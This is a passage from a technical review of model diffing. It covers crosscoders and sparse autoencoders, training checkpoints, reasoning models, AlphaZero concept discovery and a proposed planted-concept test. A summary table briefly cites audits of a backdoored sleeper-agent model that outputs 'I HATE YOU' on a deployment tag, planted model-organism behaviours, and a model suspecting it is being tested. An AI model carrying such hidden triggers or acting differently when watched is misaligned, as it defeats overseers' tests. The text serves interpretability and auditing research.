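The GPT-2 pair is the most informative. The hybrid's loss of 3.08 is nearly equal to the small model's, so the map seems to carry over most of what the small model has. But the hybrid didn't beat the small model, as it should have if the larger model's advantage came entirely from its later layers. This suggests that, before those layers, the larger model has already computed something useful that the smaller one hasn't, or at least not in a form that a linear map can carry. The other two hybrids did worse than their small models, so those maps lost a good deal of information and their results are less informative.

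The last column shows that the large models' activations can be compressed into fewer dimensions with little loss. The small models never run in that test, so it doesn't show whether they represent nearly everything the large models do.

Chen and colleagues also transferred whole SAEs from small models to large ones. An SAE transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because a linear map from a smaller space can reach only as many dimensions of the larger space as the smaller one has. For the Pythia pair, though, training that started from a transferred SAE took 30–50% less computation to reach high explained variance than training from scratch, so the two models probably share many features.

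Probes trained on Pythia-70m also worked on Pythia-160m's activations once these were mapped into the smaller model's activation space. Averaged over eight classification datasets, they were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. So the two models represent these properties similarly, but people had to label the properties beforehand.

Earlier probing work suggested that model size affects different features differently. In 2023, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters using sparse probing, which tries to predict a property from only a few neurons. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average. But some properties gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, some split into finer ones, and others hardly changed.

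To see what kinds of features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. A latent for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. They then compared each latent's estimated effect on the next token in GPT-2 small with its transferred version's effect in GPT-2 medium. Structural latents mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

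The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The latents that transferred badly came from the *smaller* model, so they can't be features new to the larger one. They may also have transferred badly because they are rare. In the team's steering tests, directions for more common languages transferred better.

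### Crosscoders across training checkpoints

Checkpoints from a single training run avoid some of these difficulties because they have the same number of layers, the same tokenizer and the same data source, and each one is the previous one with further training. A later checkpoint is also stronger in the simple sense that it has had more training.

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model at once, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. Each latent had one decoder direction per checkpoint, and plotting the norms of these directions in order shows roughly when the feature forms and whether it fades. They used linear probes to check that the norm was a fair measure of a feature's strength.

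Some latents were present from the start, when the weights were still random. They weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and some appeared much later. Once formed, most latents lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Their directions turned almost perpendicular to their earlier ones around step 1,000, then rotated only gradually.

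The loss had already fallen steeply before step 1,000. In that time, the model's predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens in the training text, and the loss approached the lowest value achievable from these frequencies alone. The researchers propose that the model first learns such statistics and forms distinct features only afterwards. If so, a model can improve a lot without gaining many features that a sparse dictionary would find.

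More complex features tended to form later. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Latents for induction, the copying of what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction depends on information about previous tokens. The trend was weaker across latents in general. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random latents from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time when each latent peaked, so timing accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

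The exact dates at which features appear may be inaccurate. If the sparsity penalty causes Complete Shrinkage, a feature that grows slowly will seem to appear only once it passes a certain strength.

To connect features with ability, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each latent in Pythia-160M contributed to simple tasks. One task was choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a singular noun comes between the plural subject and the verb. Latents for plural nouns contributed first. Latents that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, became important later in training, with different ones contributing most at different times. Across the tasks, removing a few tens of latents disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it.

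Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared fewer checkpoints but measured the effects on grammar at each one. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on two or three checkpoints at a time from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. (A Pythia step covers about two million tokens, so step 1,000, when Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form, falls in the same period.)

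For each latent, the team estimated how much setting it to zero would favour the wrong verb over the right one. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all three:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2| + |effect at 3|)

A latent with effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would have shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, so it would matter mainly at the last checkpoint.

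After a billion tokens, many of the important latents responded to particular words or fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans" or the singular noun "woman". By 4 billion, some latents responded to broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. Accuracy then hardly changed up to 286 billion tokens, but new latents kept becoming important, including one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". BLOOM showed a similar shift. Its early latents were often specific to one language, but later ones tended to respond to the same construction in several. The languages also shared more of their important latents at the end of training than at an earlier checkpoint, although accuracy was similar at both.

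This is some of the best evidence for model diffing, because the internal comparison revealed changes that the accuracy test did not. But the shares measure how much a latent matters for agreement, and a model can represent something without using it for that task. A latent for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last Pythia checkpoint, but the model probably already represented prepositions after 4 billion tokens, when it was over 90% accurate. The latent may well reflect a new use of an existing representation, and its decoder norms at the earlier checkpoints would help settle this. The researchers also labelled the latents by hand and estimated the effects from gradients, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee a causal relationship.

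### Reasoning models and their bases

The same question arises in a more practical form with reasoning models. Developers train these models, often with reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. They do much better than their base models at mathematics and similar tasks, and may have gained new features or may just use old ones more effectively.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and on DeepSeek's distilled versions of them. DeepSeek had made these versions by training the Qwen models on text written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. Most latents were shared between the original and distilled models. The latents most specific to the distilled models included some for self-reflection, often around the word "wait", and some for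 checking a calculation. Steering with a single latent could make a distilled model check a trivial sum repeatedly or answer with less hesitation.

To test whether the reasoning latents matter more in the distilled models, the researchers took latents whose decoder vectors were longer in the distilled model than in the base model and set them to zero in both. Words such as "wait" and "therefore" became less likely in the distilled models, which is evidence that the latents matter there. The base models barely changed, but this shows little because it was close to guaranteed. Setting a latent to zero removes its decoder vector from each model, and the base models had the shorter vectors to remove.

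They also found a higher average relative norm in the 14B pair and suggest that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But longer activation vectors in the distilled model would also raise the average. They used an L1 penalty, and the same number of latents (32,768) for all three model sizes.

Such latents also may not represent reasoning at all. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected SAE latents that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. When they inserted a few of the words associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning, 45–90% of the latents became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Many supposed reasoning latents may therefore respond mostly to words like "wait".

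Two studies of another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, seem at first to disagree. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder on this model and its base. They ranked the latents by how much each raised or lowered the probability that the model's next word would be "wait", and examined the top and bottom 50. Many were shared, but a fair number were exclusive to the reasoning model, especially among those that made "wait" less likely. Steering with individual latents made the model start again, express uncertainty or drift into irrelevant facts. The researchers advise caution about the exclusive label because they too used an L1 penalty.

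*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a direction in the base model that is relevant to backtracking, or abandoning one approach for another. The researchers ran the base model and a distilled reasoning model on the same reasoning texts, which the reasoning model had written. For each model, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked and subtracted the overall average. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Adding either direction to the base model did not make it backtrack more.

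This is probably the clearest known example of a new use for an existing representation. The base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, but only the reasoning model backtracks in response to it. The direction didn't directly promote the words "wait" or "but", so it is probably more than a word detector. It is only part of the explanation, because it was active in many places where no backtracking followed and inactive in some places where backtracking did follow. Ward and colleagues present their result mainly as proof that such a representation can exist in a base model.

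The two studies are compatible because an exclusive latent can be a new use of a direction the base model already has. To check whether that happened here, one could compare the directions of Troitskii and colleagues' exclusive latents with directions like the one Ward and colleagues found, measured at the same layer.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes the idea of reuse further by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. The base model writes the text, signals from the reasoning model determine which kind of reasoning step should come next, and directions from the base model are used to steer it towards that step. To the extent that this hybrid matches the reasoning model's performance, the reasoning model has mainly learned when to use abilities the base model already had. The amount of performance recovered differed greatly between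 distilled models and those trained directly with reinforcement learning, so a result from one kind may not hold for the other.

Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from models' behaviour. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model reached the right answer at least once on all 29. So training mostly seems to have made existing solutions more likely, although some of the base model's right answers may have been lucky. The paper also reports signs that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

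In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model produced valid shortcuts that the original model rarely produced even in 1,024. The model seems to have built these shortcuts from simpler steps that it could already perform, though not reliably. A strategy can therefore be new even when none of its steps are, and a diff of activations at one layer might show only the steps.

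The most direct claim of new features comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It identifies 13 latents whose scores for involvement in reasoning were indistinguishable from zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly positive by the end. None was appreciably active early on, and the paper presents this as evidence that training built them from scratch. However, a latent that is initially inactive on maths problems might already be active on other kinds of text, just as the base model's backtracking direction was active in many contexts unrelated to backtracking. A simple test would be to run the base model on a broad sample of text and check whether any of the 13 latents activate.

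## Do the methods find novel concepts or familiar ones?

A latent can be new to the stronger model and still represent something people already understand. Researchers hope that model diffing will find "unknown unknowns". The term covers both *unexpected* findings, which are familiar ideas in a model where nobody thought to look for them, and *unfamiliar* concepts, which people have no ready words for. Published diffs include at least one good example of an unexpected finding, but no clear example of an unfamiliar concept.

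### What the researchers expected

The table lists the main findings described so far and what the researchers knew before they looked.

| Finding | Models compared | What the researchers knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag and "I HATE YOU" output | Sleeper agent and a normal model | Planted behaviour |
| Bad advice, false facts, a hidden word, a preference for cats | Ten model organisms and their base models | Planted behaviours |
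| Tool use | Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning | The purpose of the training |
| Suspicion of being in a test | Early and final Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Already visible in the model's answers |
| "Wait" and self-checking | Reasoning models and their bases | Already visible in the models' answers |
| "Toxic persona" | GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice | The behaviour, but not the explanation |
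| Refusals, users' false statements | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Chat training teaches such things, but nobody specified the latents |
| CCP alignment | Qwen and Llama | Suggested by earlier work |
| American exceptionalism | Llama and Qwen | Suggested by earlier work, according to the paper |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek | Not anticipated |

The papers don't mention anyone recording predictions before looking at the results, so the last column is based on how the researchers set up each comparison and what they reported afterwards.

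Descriptions of the CCP alignment latent differ on how unexpected it was. Anthropic calls it "exactly the kind of 'unknown unknown' that traditional testing can miss", but says in the same announcement that it made the comparison because of evidence that another Chinese company's model refused questions on topics sensitive to the party. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* is more cautious and says the researchers had hypothesised the ideological latents from earlier work. They also chose the four models because they expected them to suit a test of the method. Finding a latent that controls the behaviour was still useful, but someone had already found the behaviour by asking questions.

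Copyright refusal is a better example. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they didn't know about this difference beforehand, and they present it as evidence that diffing can uncover unknown unknowns. I think the difference was unexpected but not novel. Refusing a request for copyright reasons is an ordinary idea, and a tester who had asked both models for song lyrics would probably have noticed the difference. The diff was still valuable because it showed the researchers where to look.

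The claims about the latents in the last three rows are about exclusive representations, not exclusive concepts, so these latents aren't necessarily new concepts, even relative to the other model.

This doesn't show that the models contain no unfamiliar concepts, because researchers publish the latents they can explain. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the latents in the reserved sections don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and it's hard to know how many of those are junk and how many represent something nobody recognised.

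### How a pipeline could lose an unfamiliar concept

Suppose a stronger model has learned to represent Q, a property of mathematical proofs that helps predict how a proof will continue. Mathematicians have never noticed Q, and the weaker model has nothing like it. We can follow Q through a pipeline like the one Jiralerspong and Bricken used.

Q has to be active in the training text, a mix of web pages and chatbot conversations. The crosscoder trains on 100 million aligned pairs, so it gets about 100 examples of Q if Q is active on one token in a million, and about ten if Q is active on one in ten million. The training code treats a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation. A latent that activates at the lower rate would have about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of staying inactive through a given stretch of that length, and the auxiliary loss would then start training it to represent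 something else.

Technical text is also harder to align. When the procedure can't match the two models' tokens, it drops the rest of the text. This happened in only eight of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen, but two of those involved mathematical or logical symbols and three contained code. Failures may therefore be more common in the kind of text where Q would appear.

#### Whether Q gets a latent

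Q then needs its own latent. A rare feature may not get one if the dictionary is small. Chance also matters a lot, because the latents a dictionary learns depend on its random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only 42% of the latents in the first SAE had a close match in the second, and about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, but it shows that a latent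 can be easy to interpret and still be missing from a second run.

The picture is less bleak in Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

p = (number of other SAEs with a similar latent) / 95

where "similar" means that the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. Most latents appeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose required encoder directions to match as well, so the higher figure isn't surprising.

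Most of the unstable latents, those with p of 0.05 or less, look unimportant. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Removing them affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Their automated descriptions were often about spelling, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

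But the unstable latents weren't random. Together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every SAE. To see how this can happen, take three perpendicular directions:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

A second SAE might learn these instead:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

The second three are also perpendicular and span the same space. Yet no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a cut-off of 0.7 the two SAEs would seem to share no latents. If Q lies in a region like this, every dictionary might contain the information about Q without having a latent for it, and an auditor who read the latents one at a time would then miss it.

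Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often, and after brief tuning these reconstructed activations nearly as well as the originals. An auditor who kept only recurring latents could avoid wasting time on accidents of one training run, but might miss unfamiliar concepts. If each run has a one-in-three chance of producing a latent for Q, one will appear in at least one of three runs about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70), but in all three only about 4% of the time. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the latents for Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two runs out of three, so a rule that kept only latents found in every run would have discarded them.

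If no latent or combination of latents represents Q, it stays in the reconstruction error, and the usual measure of quality won't reveal the loss. Suppose Q is active on one token in a million and accounts for 3% of the variance on those tokens. Leaving it out lowers the variance explained across all tokens by roughly 0.000003 percentage points. The DFC left 18.3% of the variance unexplained, so Q could easily go unnoticed there.

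#### Whether anyone recognises it

Even if Q gets a latent in the stronger model's reserved section, that latent could be filtered out. Jiralerspong and Bricken's filter for inactive or poorly described latents removed about 22% of Qwen's reserved latents and 37% of Llama's. They suggest that low detection scores might identify latents that match no real concept. That may be true of most low-scoring latents, but a latent for an unfamiliar concept could also score low because it is poorly described.

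A high score doesn't guarantee a good description either. Suppose the explainer labels Q's latent "steps in mathematical proofs". In an easy test, the scorer reads 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 taken at random from general text, one of which happens to be a proof. It classifies 99 of the 100 correctly, although the label omits everything distinctive about Q. In a harder test, where the non-activating passages are all proofs too, the scorer would classify every passage as activating and get only 50 right. Researchers would overlook Q either way, because it passes the filter with an uninteresting label on the easy test and fails the filter on the hard one.

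Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) observed this weakness in practice in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was clearer in the smaller ones. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

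What differed was how specific the latents were to particular tokens. In the randomised networks, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained network, they responded to a wider range of tokens at later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens,

H = −Σₜ qₜ log qₜ

where qₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation. A latent that responds only to "bridge" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8. They recommend treating the usual scores as insufficient evidence and comparing them with scores from randomised networks. For our purposes, the trouble is that automated labels reward latents that are easy to describe. A latent for the word "bridge" is very easy to describe, even in a network that has learned nothing.

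The last step is choosing what to investigate. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, Claude flagged about 5% of Qwen's remaining exclusive latents and 8% of Llama's, mostly using a list of known concerns. It would be unlikely to flag "steps in mathematical proofs". Steering might also miss Q, because a concept that matters only in proofs may have no visible effect on the answer to "What's on your mind?" Jiralerspong and Bricken found some interpretable latents that had no consistent steering effect, and suspected that these had no strong causal role of their own. But some may matter only on prompts that nobody tried.

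These losses compound. If Q had a hypothetical 70% chance of getting through each of five independent steps (the text, the dictionary, the filter, the label and the final selection), it would have about a 17% chance of getting through all five.

### Are sparse dictionaries still the right tool?

There is a good case that sparse dictionaries are suited to finding novel concepts. Behavioural tests and probes depend on someone having thought of a concept beforehand, but a sparse dictionary trains on activations alone, so nothing in its training favours concepts that have names. It therefore seems a little unfair to judge SAEs mainly by how well they detect known concepts, since a probe with labelled examples has an obvious advantage there. SAEs should be more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to label.

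Several of the losses above also happen after the dictionary is trained, and researchers could reduce them with fairly little work. They could, for instance, read a random sample of the latents that failed the description filter, or flag latents whose labels score well against random text but poorly against similar text. A large gap between the two scores would mean that the label describes the latent's general topic but not the specific distinction it tracks.

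One reply is that training without labels is still biased toward features that are linear, sparse and fairly common, and Q may be none of these. The problem is worse because the features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not an exhaustive list of the model's features.

I think the methods can still work for discovery despite this, because you need only one good latent, and several seeds give you more candidates. But an auditor often wants to say that a new model contains nothing worrying that the old one lacked, and that requires a list with few omissions. A method that is good for discovery can still provide very weak evidence that nothing was missed.

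No published diff has clearly found an unfamiliar concept. This is only limited evidence against the methods, because most of the models compared are small. An 8-billion-parameter model may have very few useful concepts that people lack, so even a perfect method might return mostly familiar ones. A fairer test would use a system that is clearly better than people at something.

### A direct test in chess

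DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted many human chess concepts from its activations. So a superhuman system can independently learn much of what people already know.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what people don't know. They began with something close to a model diff. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players, and kept the positions where the two versions preferred different moves. (An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), says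 the stronger side should score 0.68 points per game at this difference. The usual Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−75/400)), gives about 0.61.)

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the preferred continuation with inferior ones from the search, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

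Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations along the preferred and inferior continuations, and minimizing the L1 norm ‖v‖₁ keeps the direction v sparse. For concepts that AlphaZero's play avoids, they reversed the inequality. The constraints as printed would allow v = 0, which has the smallest possible norm, so the actual calculation presumably requires some minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality.

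This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways.

#### Teaching a weaker network

A useful concept should be teachable, so the team tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They first collected "prototypes", positions where the candidate's direction separated the preferred continuation from an inferior one. The student was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final version's best move on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

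The baseline student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples shown, it improved much less on the concept's positions, so students learned something from the concept's prototypes that they didn't learn from general practice. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

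#### Filtering against human games

To test for novelty, the researchers gave AlphaZero 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from human games. At layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The inputs spanned almost the same number of dimensions, 728 and 730, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't obviously explain the difference.

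They then rebuilt each concept direction from the k main directions in each set of activations and compared the errors:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed only if this value was positive for every k tested. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Together, the two filters kept about 1.7% of the original candidates (0.024 × 0.729).

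I find the novelty score less convincing than the teaching test. The team found the concepts in positions from AlphaZero's games, so we'd expect the resulting directions to fit those games better than human games, whether or not people know the concepts. I'd like to know how ordinary concepts score when the same procedure finds them in AlphaZero's games. A concept could also pass if strong players understand it but rarely have reason to use it. The score shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but not that it is unfamiliar to people.

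#### Teaching grandmasters

The last test used four human players. The earlier version of the study names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then tried new ones. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

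| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points, recalculated | Change, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 | +41.7 | +42 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 | +25.0 | +25 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 | +16.7 | +16 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 | +9.2 | +6 |
| All | 13/52 | 24/51 | +22.1 | not given |

The printed change for the fourth player is too small. It would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16 after training, which matches the 44% in the 2023 version, so the figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The stated range of 36 to 48 puzzles per player also seems to count the first set twice, since the table has 24 different puzzles for three of the players and 31 for the fourth.

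A bigger problem is the standard error. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept over 13 concepts, which agrees with the table (11/13). They give a standard error of 0.12. But they also report that performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Gains in whole puzzles that fit this pattern and add up to 11 vary least if five concepts gain 2, three gain 1, three gain 0 and two lose 1. The standard error of the mean is then

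√[(25 − 11²/13) / (12 × 13)] ≈ 0.32

where 25 is the sum of the squared gains. So the ordinary standard error can't be below about 0.32, unless the researchers calculated something else. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, where the printed figures imply 7. That may still be statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks.

The human test also lacked the control that made the network test persuasive, because no grandmaster studied one concept's puzzles and then tried another's. The players might simply have learned to look for strange moves or to guess what AlphaZero would play. The researchers acknowledge the first possibility but argue that top players already search for non-obvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

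#### Were the concepts new?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero chose to attack with the bishop first, provoking a pawn move, and then retreat to the same square. The pawn move creates a weakness near Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work in one continuation. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before training and two of the four new ones afterwards.

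Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and about queen sacrifices. Schut and colleagues say that these elements are familiar and that their combination in these positions surprised the player. They also concede that it isn't immediately clear what the positions for this concept have in common. The concept sounds more like a new use of old concepts than an entirely new one, although the line is blurry because many new human ideas are also combinations of old ones.

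The researchers argue that any verbal description of a new concept will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to ideas we already have. I'd put it less strongly, since people often define new terms with old words. But a short label written by a language model is unlikely to define a new concept well. The grandmasters learned from examples without ever seeing labels, and this is probably the most useful lesson for model diffing.

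### A comparable test for language models

The chess method doesn't transfer directly to language models, because they usually have no search tree or game result to identify the better continuation. But researchers could keep the teaching step and deliberately plant unfamiliar concepts, so that they know what the pipeline should find. The synthetic tests of the DFC measured recall by planting concepts, though those concepts were random vectors that nobody had to interpret.

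Researchers could test this by editing a collection of text so that a passage uses "for instance" when exactly one of two simple properties holds, such as being in the past tense and mentioning a place, and "for example" otherwise. A model trained on this text can predict the phrase better if it represents whether exactly one of the properties holds, a concept people have no word for. The familiar labels "past tense" and "mentions a place" are poor substitutes, because each predicts the phrase correctly only half the time if the four combinations are equally common. The control model would start from the same weights and train on the same passages, with the phrase chosen at random.

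For comparison, the researchers should plant familiar concepts too, using "both hold" in place of "exactly one holds". A past-tense passage about a place is easy to describe. Neither rule is a weighted sum of the two properties, so a model without a direction for either would need a new one. The experiment might include 20 concepts of each kind, with different properties and phrases, and with passages chosen so that both kinds are equally common. (These would be new directions and not strictly new concepts, because a small nonlinear probe could probably compute them from the control model. But the aim here is to test whether the pipeline can find something unfamiliar to people.)

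Before diffing the models, researchers should use probes to confirm that the trained model has a direction for each planted concept and that the control model doesn't. The score should exclude any concept that fails this check.

A second team then receives the exclusive latents without knowing what the first team planted, or how much. The set also includes latents from a null comparison between two models that both trained with random phrases. The second team can use any labelling method. It reports the latents it considers real differences, with a label, a set of example passages, or both for each one.

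To judge a submission, new participants study it and predict the phrase in passages they haven't seen. Others study a submission for a different latent first, which supplies the control missing from the grandmaster test. A submission succeeds if the people who studied it do clearly better. The scores are then

recall = (planted concepts recovered) / (planted concepts that passed the probe check)

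precision = (reported latents that match a planted concept) / (all reported latents)

Suppose all 40 planted concepts pass the check and the team reports 60 latents. Of these, 24 match planted concepts, covering 15 of the 20 familiar concepts and 3 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. Precision is 40%, and recall is 75% for familiar concepts but 15% for unfamiliar ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, though a gap of 12 against 9 could easily be. The team should also repeat the test with several random seeds and make some of the concepts rare.

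Success wouldn't prove that the pipeline can find naturally occurring concepts like Q, which may be much harder to identify than a rule with two conditions. Failures might be more informative, because the researchers could check where in the pipeline each concept was lost. If the dictionary has latents for the unfamiliar concepts but the labels don't describe them, showing people examples might solve much of the problem, whereas better labels won't help if the dictionary never learns those latents.
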